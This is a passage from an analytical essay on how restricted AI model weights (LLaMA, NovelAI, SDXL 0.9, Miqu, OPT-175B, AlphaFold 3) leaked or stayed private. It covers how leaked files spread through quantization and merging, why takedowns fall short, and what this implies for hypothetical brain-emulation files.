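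Runway's release of the Stable Diffusion weights doesn't count as a leak, because Runway was one of the developers and not an approved recipient. But it shows how restricted release can fail without a leak. Two organizations held the same file, they apparently disagreed about when to publish it, and the one that wanted to publish sooner did so. Emulation projects could easily have the same problem. One group might supply the brain tissue, another the scan and a third the computing, and each might think it had the right to decide on publication. They would need to agree on who decides before any of them held a finished file.

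One user in the discussion went further and argued that no model built on Stable Diffusion, including NovelAI's, could be stolen, because the original licence gave everyone the right to copy derived models. This seems to be a misreading. The licence that Esser published allows people to release derived models under different terms, as long as they keep the same restrictions on use, and it does not oblige anyone to share a derived model they have kept private. Still, a user who believed the argument would have felt free to share the NovelAI files, and such beliefs affect how far a file spreads.

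Users also reported an early copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta model, shortly before Meta released the weights for anyone to download in July 2024. This would be another early leak, with even less time before the release than in Stability AI's cases, and it would add almost nothing to what those cases show about files that an owner intends to keep restricted.

Several incidents reported as leaks or thefts in 2026 did not expose any weights. Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a mistake in preparing the software for release, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code runs on users' computers and sends requests to a hosted model, so it does not let anyone run Claude independently. But the same kind of mistake could expose a file of weights without any theft, even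 if every recipient kept to a strict contract.

The OECD also relayed Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Distillation can transfer many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It would be much less useful for copying an emulation, because a model trained on a person's answers would be closer to the diary-trained imitation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe than to a copy of the person's brain.

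Anthropic could shut out the group that had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview once it found how they were getting in, whereas Anlatan could not stop people who had the stolen NovelAI weights from using them. When Fortune (2026) covered the Mythos breach in April, the group had reportedly been using the model continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic was investigating a report that they had come in through an outside vendor's systems.

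### What the leaks reveal about approved recipients

Apart from NovelAI, the models in this section (Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Miqu) probably leaked through approved recipients or people close to them, as LLaMA probably did. Two of these four were early leaks, and there are arguments both for giving them more weight than the other two and for giving them less.

The argument for giving the leaks of Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 more weight is that somebody broke the rules to release each file even though anyone could have had it legally by waiting a few weeks. Demand for a file that would otherwise never become public might be far stronger. The public releases also limited how long each restriction was tested. If nobody had leaked SDXL 0.9 by the middle of July, it would have counted as a success for restricted release after less than a month.

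On the other side, Stability AI had already decided to release the model publicly, so recipients had little reason to feel guilty about leaking it early, and the company had little reason to screen applicants closely or trace copies. The planned release seems the stronger consideration, because most people who would share a free image generator two weeks early would probably hesitate to publish something that its makers had called dangerous, or that might be a copy of someone's mind. A file that its owner meant to keep restricted for good would therefore probably leak more slowly than the early leaks suggest.

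Even an early leak takes away the owner's chance to change its mind about publishing. Suppose Stability AI's researchers had found a serious problem during the trial period and decided not to publish. They could have cancelled the release, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, hosting sites could only have made the leaked copies harder to find, not removed them all. A trial among researchers is therefore useful for finding faults, but much less useful to a developer that plans to keep the model private if the faults are bad enough.

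The five cases are also not fully independent. Two of the models came from Stability AI, which used a similar approval process each time. The Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Miqu leaks all involved 4chan, and the project that Anlatan wanted GitHub to remove had "4chan" in its name. All five models generated text or pictures, and hobbyists could run at least some version of each on hardware they could buy or rent. SDXL 0.9, for example, needed only a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The leaks took place within 18 months, when such models were new and an active community was eager to try them at home. They are good evidence about that community but weaker evidence about files that few people want or can use.

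The intervals in the table run from the first time the owner shared the file to the first public copy. Most are limits on the true length rather than measurements of it.

| Model | Route | Owner's plan | Interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Probably a recipient | Publish soon | Less than two weeks, perhaps 5–9 days | Low: the leak and its date depend largely on one press report |
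| NovelAI | Theft from the owner | Keep private | None, as the owner never shared the file; the theft came 3 days after the service launched | High that thieves took the weights |
| SDXL 0.9 | Probably a recipient or early tester | Publish in mid-July 2023 | At most 17 days | Fairly high for the leak, low for the route |
| Miqu | Employee of an approved customer | No announced plan to publish | Between 0 and about 123 days | High for the route, on the owner's word; low for the interval |

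## How a leaked model spreads and what takedowns achieve

On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about LLaMA. The weights had been public for 17 or 18 days, and people were already running the smallest model on phones. Users had converted the files to other formats, shrunk them and trained new models from them, which made LLaMA useful to more people and harder for Meta to withdraw. Users of other leaked models blended them together until it was hard to tell what a given file contained.

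### Conversion and quantization

Meta's program for running LLaMA was written for graphics chips. On 10 March, about a week after the torrent appeared, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a replacement that ran on a computer's main processor and needed no other software. In his notes in *llama.cpp* (2023), Gerganov wrote that the main goal was to run the model on a MacBook, with each weight stored in 4 bits. He also warned that the program "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly.

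Quantizing to 4 bits is a form of rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The converter takes a small group of weights, stores a scaling factor for the group, and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 levels. Each rounding error is small, and many of them cancel out when the program adds up thousands of products. For the largest LLaMA model, the sizes are:

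- at 16 bits, 65 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes
- at 4 bits, 65 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 32.5 billion bytes, or about 33 gigabytes

The real saving is slightly smaller because the scaling factors also take up space. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) lists the smallest model at 13.48 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, whereas an exact quarter would be 3.4. At the same ratio, the largest model would need about 39 gigabytes, which an expensive laptop could still handle.

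Willison ran the smallest model on a laptop the evening llama.cpp was released and the second smallest the next morning. Willison had expected to wait a few more years for this (*Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, 2023). The two posts record how quickly others followed. Speeds are in seconds per token, where a token is a word or part of one.

| March 2023 | What happened |
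|---|---|
| 10 | Gerganov released llama.cpp |
| 11–12 | Artem Andreenko ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about 10 seconds per token |
| 12 | A developer released Dalai, which let people install and start LLaMA with two short commands |
| 13 | Anish Thite ran the smallest model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token |
| 14 | An older phone, the Pixel 5, managed one second per token |

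Later versions of *llama.cpp* included a script for converting between several file formats. It worked without the small settings files that came with LLaMA, in case a user had downloaded the files individually and missed some. By June the quantized formats had changed again, and the developers' notes advised users to requantize old models, which gave people a reason to keep the full-size originals.

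Conversion also makes a file harder to recognize. A website can block exact copies of a known file automatically, but a quantized copy contains different bytes and will not match. The website then has to rely on file names, complaints or a closer comparison of the weights.

llama.cpp remained useful after the LLaMA leak, so people who got hold of Miqu ten months after the software's release had much better tools than LLaMA's first downloaders. When llama.cpp's team later joined Hugging Face, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's effect on running models at home. The first leaked emulation might likewise spread slowly for lack of such tools, and the second might spread much faster because they would already exist.

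A mouse emulation might shrink in the same way. If its two terabytes consisted of 16-bit numbers, a 4-bit version would take about 500 gigabytes and fit on two of today's largest chips instead of seven. But nobody knows whether an emulation would tolerate such rounding. It would have to keep behaving like one particular brain, which is a stricter requirement than a language model's need to keep giving good answers.

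### Alpaca

LLaMA was trained only to predict text and did not reliably follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford fixed this for the smallest model by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on 52,000 example tasks with answers. They generated these examples for about $500 by prompting an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with an existing set of 175 hand-written tasks. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost less than $100. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003.

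Meta had invited researchers like Stanford's to apply for LLaMA, so the Stanford team could probably have made Alpaca without the leak. But the leak greatly increased the number of people who could use their work. On 13 March the team published their examples and training recipe but held back the weights. In Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, they promised to release the weights only with permission from LLaMA's creators. Manson recounts that other developers used the recipe to make their own version. They needed LLaMA's weights to do this, and by then anyone could get them.

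The European Open Source AI Index lists Alpaca's weights as published "through a diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Only people who have LLaMA's weights can use the file to reconstruct Alpaca. This was a sensible way to respect Meta's terms, and it would have kept Alpaca among approved researchers if LLaMA had not leaked.

The team also ran a public demo, which it closed on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The team could easily close the demo because it ran on computers they controlled, but the recipe stayed public.

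*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers held theirs back. But its example of misuse may not involve the leak. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said the weights came from a legitimate download.

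### Merged models

The history of the stolen NovelAI weights is harder to follow, because hobbyists merged them with other image models. In the simplest kind of merge, a program averages two models weight by weight. If *a* is a weight in the first model and *b* is the corresponding weight in the second, a merge at 0.3 gives 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. The two models must have the same structure, and the results are usually better if both come from the same original model. Many hobbyists' anime models met both conditions because they were based on Stable Diffusion.

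WarriorMama777's *OrangeMixs*, a collection of merged models popular in Japan, gives the recipes. Some use a second method, "add difference", which computes *a* + *k*(*b* − *c*), adding a share *k* of the difference between models *b* and *c* to model *a*. In November 2023, 13 months after the theft, WarriorMama777 used this method to add the difference between two NovelAI models to a new merge, with *k* at 0.25 or less in each part of the network.

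Repeated merging dilutes the earlier models. After five merges at 0.3, a model that started as pure NovelAI would get only about 17 per cent (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of its weighting from NovelAI. WarriorMama777 noticed that elements of older merges seemed to fade, and added NovelAI's weights again to restore them.

WarriorMama777 was unusually open about this, acknowledging in a disclaimer that many of the merged models used NovelAI's leaked weights and that this "should be watched carefully". But the collection's licence allows people to share the models and use them commercially, and somebody who read only the licence would not have known that part of the model was stolen.

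Other records are vaguer. The tutorial site AiTuts describes Anything V3, one of the ingredients in OrangeMixs, as a fine-tuned version of NovelAI's model, but JosephusCheung, in *ACertainThing*, understood it to be a merge of several models. Users in the *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* discussion disagreed about whether it infringed NovelAI's rights. Another hobbyist, who had built on Anything V3, listed two other ingredients only as question marks and apologized for not keeping track.

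Many later anime models are commonly believed to be built on NovelAI's weights. This is well supported for OrangeMixs and plausible for the Anything model, but nobody can say how many models it applies to. Anlatan could have checked the models' weights for traces of its own, but this would have produced statistical evidence, which is much harder to use in a takedown notice than an exact match.

### Meta's notice and Presser's reply

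Meta's notice of 20 March, sent by OpSec Online, concerned Presser's GitHub page, llama-dl. OpSec had looked at a sample of other users' copies of the page and believed that most or all of the copies infringed too. Because there were more than 100 copies, GitHub took down the whole group, 403 pages including the original. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) covers 2023, so this notice accounted for about 2 per cent of that year's total.

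The 403 pages held copies of llama-dl, a script for downloading LLaMA's weights, and not the weights. The 235 gigabytes of weights were on Cloudflare's storage service and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them, so taking down the pages did not remove the weights.

Removing copies of the download script made the fastest route to LLaMA harder to find, especially for people who did not know about the torrent. It did not affect the mirror, the torrent or existing copies of the model, and anyone who had saved the script could use it while the mirror lasted. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta also sent takedown requests about copies of the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. Those requests could remove the weights themselves, but only from the sites that received them.

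Presser's side prepared a counter-notice dated 31 March. A surviving draft, apparently written by a chatbot, argues that nobody can own the copyright in LLaMA because Meta trained it on public data and because its weights are the product of mathematics, not creative expression. The draft still has blanks for the sender's name and address, so it doesn't show what Presser sent, if anything. A counter-notice can force an owner to either sue or let the material go back online. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, for example, Hugging Face may restore the material unless the owner starts legal action within 14 business days.

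The draft's first argument is poor, since most text that is free to read online is still under copyright. The second is stronger, because copyright protects human creativity and an automatic process sets the weights. Meta was also in an awkward position. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarizes a Business Insider report that contrasted Meta's use of copyright to protect LLaMA with its arguments against applying the law to others. A laboratory might find it even harder to claim copyright in an emulation file, because the file would consist largely of measurements of somebody's brain and copyright does not cover facts. It might have to rely on contracts, trade secrecy or privacy law, and websites may respond more slowly to those claims.

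### Copies that stayed online

Anlatan had a stronger case than Meta in one respect, because nobody could argue that it had meant to share NovelAI's weights, but it still could not get rid of them. A Hugging Face page called NovelAILeak was last updated on 22 October 2022, 16 days after the theft. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November. Yet LibreSD's *NovelAI* still offered a set of the stolen models, converted to a safer file format, about a year after it was uploaded. SurpassHR's *ModelBackup* had a 4.27-gigabyte file openly labelled "NovelAI Leak" that was about two years old. Either Anlatan's complaints missed these pages or the company stopped looking.

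The GitHub project that Anlatan reported on 30 November shows how people adapt to enforcement. Anlatan had already caught the same user once. The project was called "ImageAI", but most of the copies others had made still had "NovelAI" in their names, which suggests that the user had renamed it to attract less attention. As with llama-dl, the page linked to the weights.

The leaked model's persistence after August 2024 is weaker evidence about takedowns, because that month NovelAI itself published its first anime model for research and personal use (*nai-anime-v1-full*). By then, 22 months after the leak, the company had better models to sell and may have thought the old weights no longer worth protecting. Descendants of the early anime models are still in circulation. Linaqruf's *anything-v3.0* was still on Hugging Face in 2026. That year somebody also shrank a later model with the Anything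 name from 4.1 to 1.3 gigabytes so that it could run on Android phones (*anything-v5-int8-onnx*).

Miqu stayed on Hugging Face after Mistral confirmed the leak, but Mistral never asked for its removal, so this doesn't show that a takedown would have failed. When a user asked for the model to be removed in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one person promised to upload it again if it disappeared and another said they were putting it on a torrent. They may not have meant it, but the model would have remained available if either had followed through.

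After pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These weights were not leaked, but leaked weights pose the same practical problem, because a site can enforce its rules only on its own pages.

### Why removal fails and what it still achieves

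*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes stopping further access from revoking existing copies. A developer can stop further access if websites cooperate, but has no way to revoke existing copies. Suppose 1,000 people hold a leaked file and the owner has a 99 per cent chance of removing each copy. About ten copies will survive on average, and if the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who still has a copy can supply everyone else again. In practice the chance of removing each copy would be far lower, because the owner sends notices to websites and does not know who has the file at home.

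Takedowns still help reduce the number of people who run the model. A mildly curious person may give up when the first link is dead, or when the only remaining copy comes from a stranger and might contain malware. There is no good measurement of how many people Meta's notices deterred, but the share was probably smaller than if Meta had sent them in the first week, before Dalai and llama.cpp made the other steps of running LLaMA easy.

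The effect on businesses was probably larger. A company is much easier to sue than an anonymous hobbyist, and downloading the leaked weights gave nobody permission to use LLaMA commercially. Willison warned on 11 March that building a commercial product on the weights might not be legal, and he expected LLaMA to remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because of Meta's licence.

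The value of deterring casual users depends on the harm. Deterring 90 per cent of them does almost nothing to stop one capable criminal from getting the file. But if the worry is that thousands of people will run copies of an emulation that can suffer, cutting the number of copies by 90 per cent would be a very large improvement, even though the file remained available.

### Whether the leak led to Llama 2

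Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four months after its notice to GitHub, with weights that people could download and use commercially. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, describes Meta as fighting the spread of LLaMA and then opening its successor. A user in the Miqu discussion wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak.

The timing makes it plausible that the leak had some influence on Meta. Within two weeks, volunteers had made LLaMA run on laptops and phones for free, showing Meta what it could gain from openness. The leak also gave Meta several months to see whether public weights caused a disaster. And it made another restricted release less attractive, since Meta would have had to screen applicants again with little reason to expect the files to stay private.

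But Meta had other reasons to release Llama 2 openly. It already presented itself as more open than its competitors, and Falcon was giving developers a free alternative. The leak did not force Meta to allow commercial use, since it could have kept its copyright claim and continued sending notices. Political pressure did not push it towards openness either, as the U.S. Senate letter criticizing LLaMA's "unrestrained availability" arrived only six weeks before Llama 2 came out.

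The leak probably made Meta's decision to release Llama 2 easier and may have brought it forward, but the claim that Llama 2 would not otherwise exist is much too strong. Saying more would require internal documents from Meta. Meta and NovelAI could also be generous because each had newer models to replace the leaked ones. If a file of a particular person's brain leaked from a laboratory, releasing a better version would not make the leaked file harmless.

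## Restricted files that did not leak, or surfaced late

Almost ten months before LLaMA, Meta offered researchers the language model OPT-175B on nearly the same terms. No public copy seems to have appeared for at least nine months, and when one did, hardly anyone noticed. Lists of famous leaks omit such cases, but they matter as much as the leaks for estimating how often restricted files leak.

### OPT-175B and its late public copy

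Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). The model had 175 billion weights, the same number as the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found in *OPT* that it roughly matched GPT-3 on most of the language tasks they tried. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 but not inspect it, and Meta wanted outside researchers to have a model of that size that they could inspect.

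The same kinds of people could apply as for LLaMA. Meta checked each request by hand and gave priority to published researchers with institutional email addresses and to applicants who described their planned research in detail.

Twelve weeks after the announcement, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. The ratio of roughly one approval to seven requests isn't an acceptance rate, because several people at one university may have applied and Meta was still admitting applicants gradually. An "entity" could also be a large group. If five people at each of the 668 had shared the file, more than 3,000 people would have had access to it.

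After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, someone in an online discussion said that OPT-175B, which was available only on request, still hadn't leaked. That was probably true at the time, but a folder labelled as the OPT-175B weights was public on Hugging Face by October 2023. The folder is on Neko-Institute-of-Science's page *OPT-175B-NumPy*, and a copy of that page from October 2024 dates the upload to more than a year earlier.

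The OPT-175B copy was probably uploaded in 2023. In the notes to *OPT 175B NumPy*, the uploader recommends running the model with FlexGen, which came out in early 2023. The same account, Neko-Institute-of-Science (2023), was posting converted LLaMA weights that April. If the upload took place between February and October 2023, OPT-175B had by then been on offer for 9 to 17 months. Someone may have posted another copy earlier without attracting attention, so the interval could be shorter.

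The files are probably genuine. The uploader complained that converting them had used about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as overflow memory. A model with 175 billion weights takes up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a home computer would have needed about that much disk space on top of its ordinary memory. The notes don't include the source of the original weights. The uploader may have applied to Meta for them or received them from someone who had.

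### Whether sharing OPT-175B broke the rules

Recipients of OPT-175B had more freedom than the application process suggests. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) let them "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for noncommercial research. Anyone who distributed copies had to include the licence and a line crediting Meta. The uploader included the licence.

However, the permission was personal and covered only the recipient's own research. Recipients also promised not to help anyone use the model commercially, for surveillance or for military purposes, which nobody can promise about a file that any stranger can download. The licence defines "software" without mentioning weights, so a court could have ruled either way on whether it covered them. The upload still counts as a leak in the sense used here, because people whom Meta had never approved could get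 the file.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* contains the same permission in the same words. Whoever posted LLaMA could therefore have claimed a right to distribute it, although it would have been hard to argue that a 4chan thread about role-playing chatbots was research. On the day LLaMA was announced, Guillaume Lample, one of its creators, had made the restriction look even weaker by tweeting that the weights for all the models were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced the tweet.

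Contract wording doesn't seem to have made much difference to how long files stayed private. SDXL 0.9 leaked within 17 days despite Stability AI's strict contract. Meta used a much looser licence for both OPT-175B, one of the slowest leaks on record, and LLaMA, one of the fastest.

### Why LLaMA leaked so much sooner

OPT-175B and LLaMA are the closest to a controlled comparison among restricted models, because they had the same owner, licence and eligible applicants. But the releases differed in several other ways, any of which might explain their different outcomes.

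| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| First offered | 3 May 2022 | 24 February 2023 |
| Screening | By hand, with priority for published researchers | Case by case, apparently lighter |
| Requests | Over 4,500 in 12 weeks | Over 100,000 in nearly five months |
| Approvals | 668 entities in 12 weeks | Not published |
| Size of the restricted files at 16 bits | 350 gigabytes | Four models of 13 to 130 gigabytes |
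| Hardware | 16 data-centre chips | One chip for the second-smallest model |
| Versions open to everyone | Eight smaller models, up to 66 billion weights | None |
| First known public copy | Probably after 9–17 months | After 6–7 days |

File size explains little. OPT-175B was only about 50 per cent larger than the whole LLaMA set, which came to 235 gigabytes, and would have taken two and a half hours to download at the speed of Presser's mirror. Users also reported an early copy of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, a model more than twice as large as OPT-175B.

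Hardware is a better explanation. Meta's own program ran OPT-175B on 16 V100s, specialized chips that cost thousands of dollars each. By contrast, Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes LLaMA's developers, who hoped the model would make research more democratic because its 13-billion-weight version "can be run on a single GPU", or graphics chip. Few hobbyists could have run OPT-175B in 2022. Quantizing it to 4 bits per weight would have shrunk it to about 88 gigabytes, but llama.cpp did not exist until March 2023, and by then hobbyists had LLaMA.

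Meta had also given people much less reason to want the restricted file. At the launch it let anyone download smaller OPT models with up to 30 billion weights, and it soon added one with 66 billion, so hobbyists who wanted to try the technology could start with those. With LLaMA, by contrast, Meta restricted every version, including one that would soon run on a phone.

Even someone with a room full of chips soon had no need to break rules to get a large model. The 2022 news item *GPT-Free* reported that BigScience, a research project organized by Hugging Face, hoped to release a model with about 200 billion weights.

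 It published BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, that July, and anyone could download it.

OPT-175B was not especially good for its size, either. In the same tweet, Lample noted that LLaMA's 13-billion-weight model beat both OPT-175B and GPT-3 on most benchmarks. From late February 2023, anyone thinking of leaking OPT-175B had a model that was worse than LLaMA and much harder to run. But this can't explain why OPT-175B didn't leak in the nine months before LLaMA, when it was among the best models that anyone outside a few companies could obtain.

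Public interest in language models grew sharply during those months because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Meta received about 375 requests a week for OPT-175B and nearly 5,000 a week for LLaMA, about 13 times as many. Some of that increase came from the leak, which made LLaMA famous. Still, the public copy of OPT-175B had only six likes on Hugging Face by October 2024, and Meta had apparently not tried to have it removed.

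The remaining explanation is that Meta screened applicants for OPT-175B more strictly. It probably did, and published researchers with a reputation to protect may well be less likely to post a file on 4chan. However, SDXL 0.9 soon leaked even though Stability AI required an academic email address, and Meta approved hundreds of institutions for OPT-175B. Stable Diffusion went to just over a thousand researchers and reportedly leaked within two weeks. If leaks depended mainly on the number of recipients, OPT-175B should have leaked within a month or so.

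Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The most plausible account is that few people could run OPT-175B, those who could had legal alternatives, and strict screening helped to an unknown extent. If so, the fact that it stayed private for so long is weak evidence that researchers can keep a file private when outsiders badly want it.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind published the code on 11 November 2024 and offered the weights for noncommercial use. This release was more careful than any of Meta's or Stability AI's restricted releases.

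Applicants for the weights of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 fill in a form with their name, country, organizational email address and a website showing that their organization exists. Companies are not eligible. Google aims to reply within two to three business days, which leaves little time to investigate anyone, so it probably checks the institution more than the person. Recipients may share the weights within their organization but not outside it, and may use them only if they received them directly from Google.

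Google also puts a unique identifier tied to the application in every file, and records who downloaded what. Applicants learn about the identifier before they receive the file, which may deter them from leaking it.

Some universities are stricter than Google requires. Monash University provides the *AlphaFold 3* program and reference databases on its shared computers, but each user has to request their own weights, so that they understand the legal terms. The policy also ties each copy to a named person, which would make a leak easier to trace than if a whole department shared one file.

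In September 2026, a Hugging Face page offered anyone files described as AlphaFold 3's weights. According to sokrypton's *LocalFold browser weights*, the files are for localfold.org, a website that runs protein models inside a visitor's browser. Quantized to 5 bits, they take up 265 megabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in about two seconds. A visitor who runs the model on the site receives the weights without filling in Google's form.

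Several details suggest that the files are genuine. The uploader says the weights are DeepMind's and not from OpenFold3, an open imitation. The same person has published a test score for the real AlphaFold 3, so they had probably used it, though they could have done so through Google's hosted version. A researcher with an approved copy could determine whether the files are genuine by comparing their predictions with those of the approved copy.

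It is harder to tell whether Google agreed to the upload. The uploader warns that downloading the files means accepting Google's terms, but those terms forbid using weights obtained from a third party. Google DeepMind's instructions still included that rule in June 2026, although by then it had put the code under a licence that permits commercial use. It had apparently reconsidered its terms and chosen to keep the weights restricted.

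The uploader clearly knew the rule. On another page, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, the same account explains that AlphaFold 3's weights "are not here and will not be", because Google requires people to request them directly. Google may have later given permission for the browser version, or the uploader may have thought the rule didn't cover a compressed copy for use on a website, or changed their mind. Google doesn't appear to have commented publicly.

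Unlike the people who posted LLaMA and Miqu, this uploader used an established account where they also publish other scientific software. Someone who expected trouble would probably have been more discreet, so it is somewhat more likely that the uploader had permission. But Google may not have been paying much attention. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026), Randolph reported that the company had disbanded the group behind the model.

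AlphaFold 3 is therefore only a possible leak. If the upload was unauthorized, the weights stayed restricted for up to 22 months. If Google allowed it, the weights had no known leak in that time, although Google had given them to researchers around the world.

### Free alternatives to AlphaFold 3

People who want AlphaFold 3's abilities have little need for a leaked copy. Google offers a free hosted version for noncommercial use, with some limits on which molecules it can handle. Other groups have published at least seven models with a similar design. The account that uploaded the browser weights has converted seven of them to run in AlphaFold 3's own program, so a user can switch between them by changing one setting.

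The uploader tested each one on a single artificial protein of 68 amino acids. The errors in the table measure how far the predicted positions of certain carbon atoms were from the real ones, in ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.

| Model | Developer | Error | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 0.52 | Open, commercial use allowed |
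| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 0.61 | On request, noncommercial only |
| Protenix-v2 | ByteDance | 0.67 | Open, commercial use allowed |
| RoseTTAFold3 | University of Washington | 0.99 | Open, commercial use allowed |
| OpenDDE | Aureka Research | 1.59 | Open, commercial use allowed |
| IntelliFold-v2 | IntelligenAI | 1.63 | Open, commercial use allowed |
| OpenFold3 | AlQuraishi Lab and OpenFold Consortium | 1.74 | Open, commercial use allowed |
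| chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 1.75 | Open, commercial use allowed |

One small protein is far too little to rank the models, and the uploader presents the test only as a check that the conversions work. But the test suggests that the best open models are in the same range as AlphaFold 3. Drug companies, which Google excludes, would have the strongest motive to seek a leaked copy, but they can legally use Boltz-2 or Protenix-v2 instead of risking a lawsuit over stolen weights.

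Alternatives like these probably weakened the motive to leak AlphaFold 3, as BLOOM and the smaller OPT models may have done for OPT-175B. If the browser copy is unauthorized, they didn't remove the motive entirely. Its uploader seems to have wanted convenience, since a model that loads by itself on a website is easier to use than one that users must apply for and run on a powerful computer. An owner might therefore prevent some leaks by making approved access less tedious.

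OpenFold3 was also restricted at first. An early notice on Hugging Face, *OpenFold3*, said that the model was in testing and that only the project's collaborators should request access, although it listed a licence that lets anyone redistribute the files. The developers later opened the model to everyone. Scientific projects presumably run many short trials like this one, and hardly anybody outside the field would hear about them whether or not the files leaked. This makes it very hard to count how many restricted files have stayed private.

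### Health and genetic data

Owners of medical databases have shared them with vetted researchers for much longer than owners of model weights have. The databases are also more like emulation files in one important respect, because they describe particular people who could be harmed if the data leaked.

The US National Institutes of Health runs one called dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and health information from many separate studies. A researcher who wants data on individuals must describe a project and get an official at their institution to support the request. A committee then decides whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. The researcher promises not to pass the data on or try to identify anyone. Approval covers only that project, whereas an approved recipient of LLaMA could use it for any noncommercial research.

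UK Biobank, which has data on about half a million British volunteers, also vets researchers and their projects. For years it let approved researchers download the data, but it has since moved towards hosted access, where they work on a platform it controls. Its example shows that a scientific organization can make this change without giving up outside research.

Deliberate leaks should be rarer for these databases than for AI models. Hobbyists have little use for a table of blood pressures and genetic variants, and a researcher who published one could lose their job and expose their employer to legal action. Accidental leaks are a bigger worry, because a scientist who posts analysis code could include a data file by mistake, much as Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code.

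Even a complete list of a health database's rule violations would also not translate directly into a leak rate for models or emulations. The list may include researchers who used data for an unapproved project or stored it on an insecure computer, which doesn't make the data public. An accidental upload might expose only a few columns of data about some participants. That can still harm them, whereas part of a model's weights is usually useless.

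### Hosted-only models

The access breach of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 happened faster than any of the file leaks, since the group in the Discord chat reportedly got in on the day of the announcement. The approved companies included Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can afford good security, but their security couldn't stop a group that got in through one of Anthropic's contractors.

Anthropic had already left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune learned that the model existed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. People could easily call this a leak of Mythos too, although it exposed a description of the model and not the weights.

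David Lindner, the security chief who expected the Mythos breach, also concluded that China must already have access to the model if a random online forum did. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that China has access, because the forum group had help from a contractor and a government might or might not have found a similar route. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

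Companies have protected the weights of the strongest hosted models much better. In March 2023, Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public, and noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had offered their newest models only through their own services. There is still no known public copy of the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, even though OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside users in 2020 and huge numbers of people have used its successors.

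That is a long time for files that criminals, competitors and governments would all like to have. But customers never hold those files, so this isn't evidence of whether customers could be trusted with them. The comparable people are the employees who can copy the weights, but they are fewer than a company's customers, their employer can monitor them, and they stand to lose well-paid jobs.

The absence of public copies also doesn't rule out a secret theft. That possibility matters a lot to a company worried about a foreign government, but it matters less for judging how likely a file is to reach the public.

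Hosted models have a good record, with the obvious exception of NovelAI's, whose weights were stolen. Anlatan, NovelAI's developer, was a small company with a new product and presumably spent far less on security than Google or OpenAI. A hosted file is only as secure as the host's computers, and a university laboratory hosting a brain emulation would probably have a security budget closer to Anlatan's.

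## From cases to a leak rate

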